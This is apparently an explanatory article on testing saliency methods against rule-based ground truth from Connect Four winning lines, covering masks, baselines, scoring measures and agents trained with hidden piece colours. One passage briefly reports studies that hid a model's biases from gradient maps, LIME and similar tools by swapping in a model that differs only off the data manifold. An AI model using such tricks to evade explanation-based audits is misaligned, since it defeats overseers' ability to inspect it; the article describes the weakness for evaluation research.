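# Testing explanation methods against ground truth from game rules: Connect Four winning lines and related cases

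## What the test measures and why a game can supply the answer

Saliency methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque machine-learning models understandable to people. Given one decision of a model, a saliency method scores every part of the input. The scores together form a saliency map, also called an attribution, which should show how much each part mattered. On most data nobody knows what the right map looks like, so it is hard to tell a good method from a bad one. The board game Connect Four is an exception, at least in positions like this one:

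```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  B  .  .  .
3   .  .  .  R  .  .  .
2   .  .  B  B  .  .  .
1   .  B  R  R  R  *  .
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Two players, Red and Blue, take turns dropping pieces into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. A piece falls to the lowest free cell of its column, so a player chooses only the column. The first player to get four of their own pieces in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. If the board fills up with no such line, the game is a draw. Here Red drops a piece into column 6, and it lands on the star, giving Red four in a row across columns 3 to 6.

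Suppose that Red is a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, and that it gave column 6 a probability of 95%. Anyone who knows the rules will say that, of the eight pieces already on the board, the three red ones on the bottom row mattered for that choice. These are the line pieces, which the winning move joins into a line of four. The red piece halfway up column 4 is not part of the line. The blue piece in column 2 blocks the other end of the row, and a human player would probably notice it, but Red's move would still win if that cell were empty. The test checks whether an explanation method gives its highest scores to the three line pieces.

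### How the methods arrive at a map

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) ran this test on a Connect Four network and sorted saliency methods into three families.

The first method uses gradients. The network receives the board as a grid of numbers, such as a 1 wherever there is a red piece. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of column 6 would change if that 1 dropped slightly, say to 0.99. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. A board with 99% of a red piece never occurs in the game, so it is a mild case of an off-manifold input, which is an input unlike anything the model trained on. The model's output on such an input may be meaningless.

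The second family modifies backpropagation, which computes gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepShap keep the backward pass but replace the chain rule with other rules, producing a relevance score for each input cell. These methods are very fast, but their designers chose the rules heuristically, and no theorem guarantees that the scores measure what they are meant to.

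Methods of the third family hide part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) places 26 published methods in this family and finds that they differ in how they remove a feature, which output they examine, and how they combine the results into one score per feature. Removing a feature is awkward in photographs because something has to replace the missing pixels. In Connect Four, a tester can hide a piece's colour while still showing that the cell is occupied.

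The boundaries between the families are loose. LIME runs the model on many altered inputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. Wäldchen and colleagues group it with the gradient methods, while *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) groups it with the methods that remove features.

### Three ways to credit a piece

Even once the method of removal is settled, there are several ways to turn removal into credit. All of them can start from a characteristic function, a concept from cooperative game theory that assigns a value v(S) to every subset S of the features. Here v(S) is the probability the network assigns to column 6 when it is given only the colours of the pieces in S. For example, suppose an idealised player in the position above always chooses column 6 if it can see the colours of all three line pieces, and never chooses it otherwise.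 Then v(S) is 1 for every subset that contains those three pieces and 0 for the rest.

Single-piece removal, also known as ablation or occlusion, scores a piece by how much the output falls when that piece alone disappears:

score of piece i = v(all pieces) − v(all pieces except i)

Each line piece scores 1 because hiding it drops the value from 1 to 0, while the other five pieces each score 0 because hiding any one of them leaves the value unchanged.

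The Shapley value asks for more work. Imagine revealing the pieces one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the value rises when piece i appears. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ over all orders π of [ v(pieces before i in π, plus i) − v(pieces before i in π) ]

where d is the number of pieces. With eight pieces there are 40,320 orders. The value jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment when the last of the three line pieces appears, and each of them comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and the other pieces get 0. The scores add up to 1, which is the whole difference between showing everything and showing nothing. That is one of four conditions (the others concern symmetry, linearity and features that contribute nothing) that the Shapley value alone satisfies together.

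A minimal sufficient set, or prime implicant, is a set of features that guarantees the decision by itself but no longer does so if any feature is removed. Its definition involves no averaging. In the example, the only such set is the three line pieces. Wäldchen and colleagues describe searching for the smallest such set, which is slightly stricter because a set can have no unnecessary features even when a smaller sufficient set exists elsewhere on the board.

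All three identify the same pieces as important here and differ only in the numbers, because the example has a single reason with three necessary parts. If either of two pieces were enough for the decision, hiding one would change nothing, so single-piece removal would give both a score of zero.

Relying on the Shapley value alone has two problems. First, it has to be approximated in practice, because the number of subsets grows from 256 for eight pieces to more than a billion for thirty. Second, the conditions that define it concern only how a method shares out v. They don't guarantee that v means anything when the network has to act on a board with most of its colours missing. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that most of the popular methods for neural networks are procedures with no defining property, so the only way to find out whether they are any good is to test them.

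### Why a map is hard to judge by looking at it

Suppose the highest scores in the map for column 6 are on the blue piece in column 2 and the red piece halfway up column 4, neither of which is in the line. The method may be bad, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on pieces outside the line, and the map would look the same either way. Perhaps, in the games the network trained on, a blue piece at the left end of three red ones usually meant that the right end was the place to play, and the network came to rely on the blue piece.

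*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lays out the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty explanation method. An observer who judges by how the map looks reaches the right conclusion only when both are sound. Good-looking maps can therefore mislead too. A method that simply favours pieces near the bottom centre would highlight the right three pieces in the position above, whatever the network was doing. This is arguably the worse mistake, because it supports trust in a model that may not deserve it.

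Comparing methods with one another doesn't solve the problem, because they often give conflicting maps for the same model and input, and a majority of them could be wrong. Researchers have instead proposed many automatic measures of quality, but these have not produced agreement. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) report in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that several studies have since tested the measures themselves and found many of the widely used ones unreliable and unstable across settings. They attribute this largely to the lack of anything external to check against, and compare it to grading a clustering of data when nobody knows the true clusters.

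The obvious remedy is to find data for which the answer is known. Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 references for comparison with a known answer, more than for any other group of measures.

### Known answers of two kinds

"The answer" can mean two things. Rule-based ground truth is the set of features that make the decision correct under the rules of the task, while model-based ground truth is the set of features that drove the model's output. For the strange network above, the rule-based answer is still the three line pieces, but the model-based answer includes the blue piece in column 2. A test against the rules would penalize a method for correctly reporting the network's reliance on that blue piece.

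Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between the process that generated the data and the behaviour of the model. They think an explanation should describe how the model produces its prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. To find out what the model relies on, they use artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts, where they can delete the wings cleanly and measure how far the output falls. Photographs of real birds don't allow this, because whatever replaces the wings may itself affect the output.

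A second pair of terms describes the map rather than the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and plausibility as how well it fits human expectations. A map can have either without the other. A faithful map of the strange network is implausible, and a method that always favours the bottom centre produces plausible maps with no fidelity.

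Agreement with model-based ground truth is fidelity more or less by definition, but it is less clear what agreement with rule-based ground truth measures. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, keeps an online catalogue of the measures. According to its entry on known answers, the comparison measures fidelity if the way the data was produced fixes a single reason for each label, and plausibility if the reasons come from human judgement or a heuristic. A winning line seems to meet the condition for fidelity, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the entry also notes that the whole comparison assumes a model with accurate predictions is using the intended reason, which the rules of a game don't guarantee.

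The catalogue classes the chess dataset from *Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022), some 30 million positions with explanations attached, as human-annotated data. That category also includes labels from heuristics and proxies. The catalogue cites the same paper for the point that a model may find valid reasons missing from the labels. Agreement with a winning line therefore seems best read as evidence of fidelity whose strength depends on how likely the network is to have found the move in some other way. Which kind of ground truth should count is disputed, and the question becomes pressing when several reasons support the same move.

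### What the game supplies, and what it leaves open

The rules of Connect Four are exact, so a short program can replace an annotator. The grid contains 69 sets of four cells that could form a line (24 horizontal, 21 vertical and 24 diagonal), and the program checks which of them the last piece completed. Researchers at ML2R, a German competence centre for machine learning, compared explanations with ground truth on Connect Four data. ML2R says they used a game because one usually can't identify the deciding features in real-world data unambiguously.

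The input is also small, with 42 cells that are each red, blue or empty. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that neighbouring cells on a board depend on each other much less than neighbouring pixels do. A random arrangement of pieces can be a position from a real game if the numbers of red and blue pieces balance, whereas a random arrangement of pixels is almost never a picture of anything. This makes it much easier to train a network on boards with some of the colours missing. The game is also complex enough that using a neural network for it is reasonable.

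Connect Four has about 4.53 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), and two programs playing each other can produce as many finished games as a tester needs. A tester can also check the quality of a move. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed an 89.6-gigabyte table that classifies every position as a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. With this table, or a solver that finds the same result by search, the tester can exclude positions where the network played badly.

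Knowing that a move is correct doesn't explain why it is correct, though. Böck confirms that the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, with the winning line completed on the 41st move of the game if both sides play perfectly. The opening move is therefore provably correct, but the board is empty when the player makes it, so no pieces can explain it. In the middle of a game there are plenty of pieces, but the reason a move is good may be a tree of variations that no small set of them captures. The rules give a short and exact reason only when a player is about to complete a line. Even then, a single piece can complete two lines at once, so the answer is no longer just the three pieces already in one line.

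The other gap, which the strange network illustrates, is that the rules determine why column 6 wins but not how the network found it. Wäldchen and colleagues infer that their network attends to the pieces a winning move joins, because it almost always finds such a move when there is one. This inference is reasonable for the network's play across thousands of boards. A habit such as "play to the right of the row when Blue has closed off the left" would fail in a great many positions, so a network that wins nearly everywhere must be detecting lines of three in some form. But on any single board, the network may have found the right column by a shortcut that happens to work there, and the winning line would be exactly the same.

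## Deriving the ground truth from a winning line and scoring against it

When a move wins immediately, a short program can compute the ground-truth mask, which is the set of pieces that make the move a win under the rules. Choosing which boards to keep and how to combine the scores is harder, because these choices can change which explanation method looks best.

### From the winning move to the mask

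The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the board as it stood just before the winning move, since that is the input on which the network chose the move.
2. Find the landing square, the lowest free cell of the chosen column.
3. Walk away from the landing square in both directions along the row, the column and each of the two diagonals. Count the mover's pieces until an opposing piece, an empty cell or the edge of the board ends the walk.
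4. Wherever the two counts for a direction add up to three or more, the move completes a line. Put the counted pieces into the mask.
5. Leave out the new piece.

On the following board each side has ten pieces, and Red wins by playing column 4:

```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  R  .  R  .  .
3   .  R  B  *  B  R  .
2   B  B  R  R  R  B  B
1   B  R  B  B  R  B  R
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
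```

The walks from the star give these counts:

| Direction | Red pieces on one side | Red pieces on the other side | Length with the new piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column | 1 (column 4, row 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Rising diagonal | 2 (column 3, row 2; column 2, row 1) | 1 (column 5, row 4) | 4 |
| Falling diagonal | 1 (column 3, row 4) | 1 (column 5, row 2) | 3 |

Only the rising diagonal reaches four, so the mask holds its three red pieces. The other seven red pieces stay out, although some of them look relevant. Three red pieces sit side by side in row 2, for example, but Blue has blocked both ends. (A move that completes lines in two directions, or a run of five or more, gives a mask of more than three pieces.)

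The new piece is part of the line, but it isn't on the board when the network picks a move, so no method can give it a score. If the mask included it, even a perfect method would miss a quarter of the mask. Running the methods on the finished board wouldn't help, since the network would have to pick a move in a game that is already over.

### Which boards enter the test

Wäldchen and colleagues let their network play against itself and collected 500 final boards, which must mean the boards just before the winning move. They kept only boards on which the network gave that move a probability of at least 90%. For each board, they took a method's three highest-scored pieces and counted how many belonged to the winning line. This hit count runs from zero to three.

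A network that always plays its most likely move would repeat the same game against itself, so the 500 boards presumably come from games in which it sampled its moves from its probabilities. Some games will still repeat, so a tester should check for duplicates. Mücke and Pfahler skipped the first ten moves of every chess game for this reason.

Some filter is clearly necessary, because the winning line can't explain the network's choice when it chooses a move that doesn't win. Other benchmarks also drop the cases that the model gets wrong. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests explanation methods on artificial tables of data, excludes them because the model may have used different features to reach the wrong answer. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) used artificial images with a known shape hidden in noise and kept only those that all the relevant models classified correctly.

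The 90% threshold is stricter than that, and it can also remove boards on which the network plays perfectly. Suppose three red pieces lie side by side on the bottom row with a free cell at each end. Playing either end column wins immediately and earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. If the network puts 50% on each, the board fails the filter even though all the probability is on winning moves. Removing such a board seems unnecessary, since the same three pieces are the ground truth for both columns.

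It is different when the two winning columns belong to separate lines, A and B. Take an idealised network that splits its probability evenly when it sees both lines, and puts everything on the remaining one when it can't see the other. The chosen move completes line A. Single-piece removal then gives:

- for a piece of line A: 0.5 − 0 = +0.5
- for a piece of line B: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

The pieces of line B count against the chosen column because they draw probability away from it. This correctly describes the network, but the mask for the chosen move contains only line A. A tester who ignores the signs of the scores gets six pieces tied at 0.5, and a random choice of three matches line A only one time in 20. Leaving such boards out of the main test is reasonable.

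To treat the two cases separately, one could apply the 90% threshold to the total probability of all winning columns and report boards with two winning columns as a separate group. Wäldchen and colleagues don't report how many boards their filter removed. The number may be small, since an opponent who faces two threats will usually block one, which leaves a single winning column.

The filter could also change the mix of winning lines. If the network's confidence is lower for diagonals than for rows, the sample will contain a smaller share of diagonals than actual play does, and a method that does poorly on diagonals will score higher than it should. Counting the lines in each direction before and after filtering would show whether this happens.

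### One score per piece

The network's input has three channels, each a grid of 42 numbers, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the free cells. Many methods score each of these 126 numbers separately, but the mask refers to pieces. For every occupied cell, Wäldchen and colleagues therefore add the absolute values of the scores in the red and blue channels. They ignore the free-cell channel and all scores on empty cells. They state this rule for a tournament in which the methods play against each other, and presumably used it for the winning-line test too.

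Dropping the signs can change the outcome a lot. On the board above, Blue has three pieces on the diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner, and the cell Blue needs to complete it lies directly above the star. Normally Red should stay out of column 4, because a red piece there would let Blue play on top of it and win. Here the danger is irrelevant, since Red wins first, but a network that has learned this caution may still become slightly less keen on column 4 when it sees those blue pieces. Some made-up scores show the effect:

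| Piece | Red channel | Blue channel | Sum with signs | Sum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, column 2, row 1 (in the line) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Red, column 3, row 2 (in the line) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Red, column 5, row 4 (in the line) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Blue, column 3, row 3 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Red, column 4, row 2 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.28 |

If all other pieces score close to zero, the sums with signs give three hits. Without signs, the top three are the blue piece, the line piece in column 2 and the red piece in column 4, which gives one hit. Dropping the signs can also inflate the number of hits, because a line piece with a strongly negative score counts as a hit even though the method has marked it as a reason against the move.

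Another problem with the last row of the table is that a plain gradient can be large there even though the cell holds a red piece and its blue-channel entry is therefore 0. The gradient measures how the output would change if that entry increased slightly, but no real board has a cell that is red and partly blue. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input avoid this problem because they give the entry a score of 0.

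Ignoring signs makes sense for the tournament, where a method selects half of the piece colours to show to the network before it moves, and a colour that counts against a move may be worth showing. But the mask in the winning-line test contains only pieces that support the move, so signed sums seem a better match for methods whose signs have a meaning. Reporting the sums both with and without signs would take almost no extra work.

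Other researchers have merged channels differently. Mücke and Pfahler had twelve channels per square, one for each type and colour of chess piece, and took the largest absolute value. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested explanations of a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. They found no consensus on how to merge a picture's three colour channels, so they tried ten ways, four of which discard negative scores at the start. For each method and measure, they reported whichever way gave the best result. This keeps an unlucky choice from making a method look bad, but it also inflates every method's results a little, and more so when the test set is small. With only 500 boards, it would be safer to choose the merging rule on one set of boards and report the results on another.

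Scoring also needs a rule for ties. Wäldchen and colleagues break them at random for their Frank-Wolfe method, which searches for a small set of pieces that keeps the network's decision intact and often gives several pieces the maximum score of 1. If a method gives the top score to six pieces, including all three line pieces, drawing three of them at random yields 1.5 hits on average and all three hits only 5% of the time. This is arguably fair, since the method hasn't separated the line from the other three pieces. A tester can avoid the randomness by computing the probability of each hit count instead of drawing once.

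Leaving ties to a software library's sorting routine is dangerous because many routines keep tied items in their original order. If the program lists the cells row by row from the bottom, the routine will pick three pieces from the bottom row for an all-zero map, and winning lines are fairly common in that row.

### What a guess would score

A hit count means little until one knows how often a guess would do as well. Suppose a method ranks n pieces at random and three of them form the line. There are C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 equally likely sets of three. Exactly one of these sets contains the whole line, and 3(n−3) of them contain two of its pieces. Hence:

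P(three hits) = 1 / C(n,3)

P(two or more hits) = (3(n−3) + 1) / C(n,3)

The board above has 20 pieces, so there are C(20,3) = 1,140 ways to choose three of them. On boards like this, a random ranking finds the whole line 1 time in 1,140 and at least two of its pieces 52 times in 1,140, or 4.6%. Compared with chance, a method that finds two pieces on a fifth of all boards looks impressive.

A method that picks three of the mover's own ten pieces at random uses whose turn it is but no information about lines. There are C(10,3) = 120 possible picks, so it finds the whole line on 1 board in 120. It finds at least two of the line's pieces on 22 in 120, or 18%, which is four times as often as the random ranking.

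In their chart of the winning-line test, Wäldchen and colleagues show only one uninformed baseline, Random, which gives every input a random score. Random treats all pieces alike, so it corresponds to the 1 in 1,140. The chart should also include an own-colour baseline, because a method could easily favour one colour for reasons unrelated to lines. For instance, the network's weights on the mover's channel may be larger.

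Colour is part of the right answer because an opposing piece can never belong to the winning line. A method that avoids opposing pieces has therefore got something right. The own-colour baseline leaves the method's hits in its score and shows how many of them require only colour.

The baseline matters most in short games:

| Pieces on the board | Three hits, any colour | Two or more, any colour | Three hits, own colour | Two or more, own colour |
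|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 56 | 29% | 1 in 4 | 100% |
| 12 | 1 in 220 | 13% | 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,140 | 4.6% | 1 in 120 | 18% |
| 30 | 1 in 4,060 | 2.0% | 1 in 455 | 8.1% |

With eight pieces on the board, the mover has four, three of which form the line. Any choice of three from those four includes at least two line pieces. A sample with many quick wins can therefore make a colour detector look like a good explanation method. The right chance level for 500 boards is the average of the formula over those boards, which a program can compute exactly without simulating guesses.

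Clark and colleagues compared sixteen explanation methods for images with four baseline maps that ignore the model: random noise, the image itself and the output of two standard edge detectors. In some settings, one of the edge detectors outperformed nearly all the explanation methods.

Stricter baselines are possible in Connect Four too. Suppose a guesser also knows the landing square and picks only among the mover's pieces within three cells of it along a row, column or diagonal. On the board above, eight of the ten red pieces qualify, and the guesser gets two or more hits 29% of the time.

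A tester can also build the chance level into the score. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) does this for a different measure by subtracting the share of truly relevant features and rescaling, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1. The same correction for hits would be:

corrected score = (average hits − chance) / (3 − chance)

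On boards with 20 pieces, the random ranking averages 0.45 hits by chance and the own-colour guess averages 0.9. A method that averages 1.5 hits scores 0.41 with the random ranking as the baseline and 0.29 with the own-colour guess.

### Other ways to compare a map with the mask

Precision is the share of selected pieces that are in the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the method selected. With three selected pieces and three in the mask, both equal the hit count divided by three. Arras and colleagues call this quantity relevance rank accuracy, and they always select as many features as the mask contains. The choice of measure matters only when the mask contains more than three pieces.

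The full distribution of hit counts is more informative than the average. A method that finds the whole line on half of the boards and nothing on the rest averages 1.5 hits, and so does a method that alternates between one hit and two. The distribution distinguishes these two methods, which matters to someone relying on the maps.

The hit count ignores ranks below third place, so if two line pieces come first and second, the score is the same whether the third comes fourth or last. Rank measures distinguish these cases. The most common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen line piece outranks a randomly chosen other piece. With 20 pieces, the AUROC is 0.98 if the third line piece comes fourth and 0.67 if it comes last. *Explain Your Move* (2019) used ROC curves to compare saliency maps for 100 chess puzzles with the pieces that three strong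 players had marked as important.

However, the own-colour guess can still get a respectable AUROC. Suppose a map gives random positive scores to the mover's ten pieces and zero to the opponent's ten. Each line piece then ranks above all ten opposing pieces and, on average, above half of the mover's seven other pieces, so the AUROC averages 0.79.

The hit count and AUROC ignore how large the scores are. If a map of twenty pieces gives the three line pieces 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 and every other piece 0.28, it gets three hits and a perfect AUROC, but anyone looking at it would see almost the same shade on every piece. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that classify molecules, makes this point about its own use of AUROC. A perfect value guarantees that some threshold separates the relevant parts from the rest, but in practice the user doesn't know the threshold. The hit count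 has the same weakness because the tester has to know that the answer consists of three pieces.

Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask, and it does depend on size. For the nearly uniform map it is only 0.16. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small tests for explanation methods, uses this share as its default measure wherever the ground truth is a mask. The following values are for the board with 20 pieces, with averages for the two guesses:

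| Measure | Random scores on all pieces | Random scores on own pieces | Nearly uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit count | 0.45 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Highest-scored piece is in the line | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

*xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing explanations of time series, includes all of these except the raw hit count. The check on the single highest score, known as the pointing game, is the crudest. Arras and colleagues note that a method can do well at it on photographs by always pointing at the centre.

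Mass accuracy also has a weakness, because a map that puts its entire score on one line piece gets a perfect 1.0. In Connect Four such a map is incomplete. Two red pieces on a diagonal aren't enough for a winning move, so a network that really detects the win needs all three. Clark and colleagues regard the same property as an advantage for their images, since a model may recognise a shape from some of its pixels, and an explanation that shows only those pixels is just as correct. For Connect Four, though, the hit count seems the better main measure, with mass accuracy as a check on how clearly the line stands out.

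Measures of distance are more treacherous. They treat the mask as a map with a 1 for each line piece and a 0 for each other piece, and compute how far the method's scores are from it. Consider three maps of the same board:

- 10 on each line piece and 0 elsewhere: Euclidean distance 15.6
- 0 everywhere: distance 1.7
- 0.1 on each of three wrong pieces and 0 elsewhere: distance 1.7

The perfect map comes last by a wide margin because its numbers are large. This can happen in practice, since explanation methods don't share a common scale. It happens even with the idealised player from the first section. Single-piece removal and the Shapley value identify exactly the same pieces, but removal gives each line piece a score of 1, for a distance of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3, for a distance of 1.15. In the chess experiments of Mücke and Pfahler, one method's average distance for a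 single square exceeds 20, which is possible only with unscaled maps.

Dividing each map by its largest score removes the worst of this. It still leaves a penalty for unequal scores among the line pieces, although the rules of the game give no reason to require equal scores from a real network.

Some measures first scale the map and the mask to the same total and then compare the two distributions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use two such measures. Clark and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of the map's score must be moved, and how far, to match the mask. It gives partial credit for near misses. This makes sense for pictures, where a pixel just outside the edge of a shape is almost right, but in Connect Four a piece outside the winning line is equally wrong however close it is to the line.

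The cell with the star belongs to 13 of the 69 possible lines, while a corner cell belongs to only three. So a method that merely favours the middle of the board will tend to beat chance, much like the centre pointer on photographs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a variant of AUROC designed to reduce this advantage. In Connect Four, a tester could do something similar by adding a baseline that always picks the mover's most central pieces.

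Which method ranks best can depend on the measure. *AGOP-IxG*, which proposes a gradient-based method of the same name, reports that its method puts the smallest share of its scores on irrelevant features in every dataset, but on one of them LIME has better precision among the top features, 0.915 against 0.895. A gap that small would be hard to trust in a test with 500 boards, where a share of around 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

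## Training a model that can play with piece colours hidden

Even a faithful method gets a low hit count if the network relies on pieces outside the winning line, as the strange network in the first section does. A tester therefore has to find out what the network uses before grading any method.

*XAI-Units* trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three explanation methods put about 95% of their scores inside the shape. When some shapes appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, the same methods put only about half of their scores there. The second network had learned to rely on the background, though its accuracy was 93%, compared with 86% for the first.

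Even a model with perfect accuracy can ignore some of the relevant information. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures while using only the objects at the edge. They connect this to the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

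### What a 99% success rate shows

In Connect Four, a similar worry is that the network checks only part of the line, such as the two pieces nearest the landing square. As evidence against this, Wäldchen and colleagues report that the policy network of their agent trained with hidden colours finds a winning move in 99% of cases. They don't say how many boards they tested, where these came from or how many colours the network could see.

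Picking at random among seven open columns would find a single winning column 14% of the time, so the figure rules out most crude strategies. But it covers only boards with a winning move. A network that ignores the third piece in the line would also choose the right column on many of those boards. It would make its mistakes on boards where the third piece is blue and the move doesn't win.

A stronger check would use pairs of boards. Take the 20-piece board from the previous section, where Red wins in column 4, and swap the line piece in column 5, row 4 with the blue piece in column 7, row 2:

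```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  R  .  B  .  .
3   .  R  B  *  B  R  .
2   B  B  R  R  R  B  R
1   B  R  B  B  R  B  R
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Each side still has ten pieces, but playing column 4 is now a blunder instead of a win. Red no longer completes a line there, and Blue can then play on top of the new piece to complete the diagonal from the bottom left corner. A network that uses the whole line should give column 4 a high probability before the swap and a very low one afterwards.

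This check measures how the output changes when a piece changes, which is nearly what single-piece removal does. Using it to grade explanation methods would therefore be unfair, but it is a reasonable way to decide whether a network is suitable for the test.

### What goes wrong when part of an input is missing

Single-piece removal and the Shapley value both need the network's output when some features are missing. An ordinary network accepts only complete inputs, so the usual solution is to define the missing output as an average:

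v(S) = E[ f(y) | y agrees with the real input on S ]

Here f is the network's output, and y runs over complete inputs, weighted by how likely each one is given the visible part. For photographs, nobody knows these probabilities. In practice, programs fill the gaps with black or random pixels, which gives the network an off-manifold input.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a photograph of a bird, taken from earlier work by Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta. A program searched for the smallest set of pixels that a network would still classify as "bird" when all the others were replaced with random values. The pixels it chose formed a bird's head that wasn't in the photograph. This happened because the program drew the random values independently of the pixels it kept, so the outline of the kept pixels stood out against the noise and the network recognised the shape. If the program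 had filled the gaps realistically, the area around a patch of black pixels would probably have been black too, and no head would have appeared.

This kind of search also did far better than competing methods on a common test of explanations, which hides pixels and measures how well the model still classifies the image. Anyone relying on that test would have preferred the method that drew the extra head.

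Zhang and colleagues measured how much such effects can distort a test. Because they set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of certain colours, they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They then added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count. They ranked explanation methods by three tests that change pixels, with and without this disturbance, and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. The disturbance lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for a test that gradually inserts pixels, from 0.61 to 0.47 for one that deletes them, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the third, Sensitivity-N.

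Even a small error in the filler colour can change whether an explanation method passes a test. Occlusion passed the test of Zhang and colleagues when it replaced pixels with the pictures' true background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel, but failed when it used black.

Off-manifold inputs also make it possible to deceive people. Wäldchen and colleagues list studies in which researchers hid a model's biases from gradient maps, LRP, LIME, DeepShap and other methods by replacing the model with one that gives the same outputs on real data but behaves differently elsewhere.

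### Hiding the colour but not the piece

The remedy that Wäldchen and colleagues propose is to train the network on incomplete boards from the start, so that a board with missing colours is a familiar input. In the network's three input channels, hiding a colour replaces the piece's 1 with a 0:

| Cell | Red channel | Blue channel | Free-cell channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
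| Piece with its colour hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free cell | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third channel is redundant when the board is fully visible. When colours are hidden, it lets the network distinguish a piece of hidden colour from an empty cell, so the network can still determine which columns are full and where a new piece will land. The same approach would work for Go and Hex, but not for chess or checkers, where legal moves depend on the colour and type of the pieces.

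Hiding colours also fits the ground-truth mask better than removing whole pieces would. On the original 20-piece board, the winning piece rests on the red piece in column 4, row 2. If that red piece were deleted, the winning piece would land a row lower and miss the diagonal, so the red piece would seem important. But its colour doesn't affect the win, and the mask leaves it out.

The training helps only methods that switch colours fully on or off, so gradients still depend on off-manifold boards.

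Hidden colours can also leak. The players alternate, so 20 pieces always means ten of each colour. If a tester hides only the three red line pieces, the network can see ten blue pieces and seven red ones, which implies that the three unknown pieces are red. In general, the counts give away every hidden colour whenever all the hidden pieces belong to one player. With m hidden pieces, r of them red, there are C(m,r) colourings that fit the counts:

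| Hidden pieces | Colourings that fit the counts | Colourings with all three line pieces red |
|---|---|---|
| The three line pieces | 1 | 1 |
| The three line pieces and three blue pieces | 20 | 1 |
| The three line pieces, two other red pieces and five blue pieces | 252 | 21 |

This affects single-piece removal most, because a player who counts the pieces can always work out the colour of one hidden piece. Hiding one piece would therefore never change that player's output, and every piece on the board would score zero, including those in the winning line.

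Wäldchen and colleagues don't report whether their agents learned to count. Counting the red pieces would be easy for a network, since it only requires adding up one channel. A tester could check for this by hiding a line piece alone and then together with a blue piece. If the output falls much further in the second case, and hiding the blue piece alone has little effect, the network is probably counting.

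The layout of the board also reveals some hidden colours. Because the game is still going, a hidden piece that would complete a line of four with three visible red ones must be blue. The bottom piece in the centre column is probably red, since the centre is the first player's best opening. Hiding a piece's colour therefore doesn't always withhold that information from the network, though this doesn't make the network's output meaningless.

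### The three agents

Wäldchen and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The network plays against itself, and PPO raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected while limiting how much a single update can change the probabilities. Stronger programs combine a network with a search through possible continuations, but the researchers left out the search because it would have influenced the choice of move, and they wanted to explain the network's own decision.

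The network has four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by five fully connected layers. It splits into two outputs, the policy and an estimate of the final result. A win earns 1, a draw 0, a loss −1 and an illegal move −2. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.75 per step, so the winning move gets the full credit of 1, while a move five steps earlier gets only about 0.24. This suits the test because the moves it examines get the most credit.

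Before each move, the training program draws a share at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and hides the colours of that share of the pieces, rounded down. The agents differ only in the maximum:

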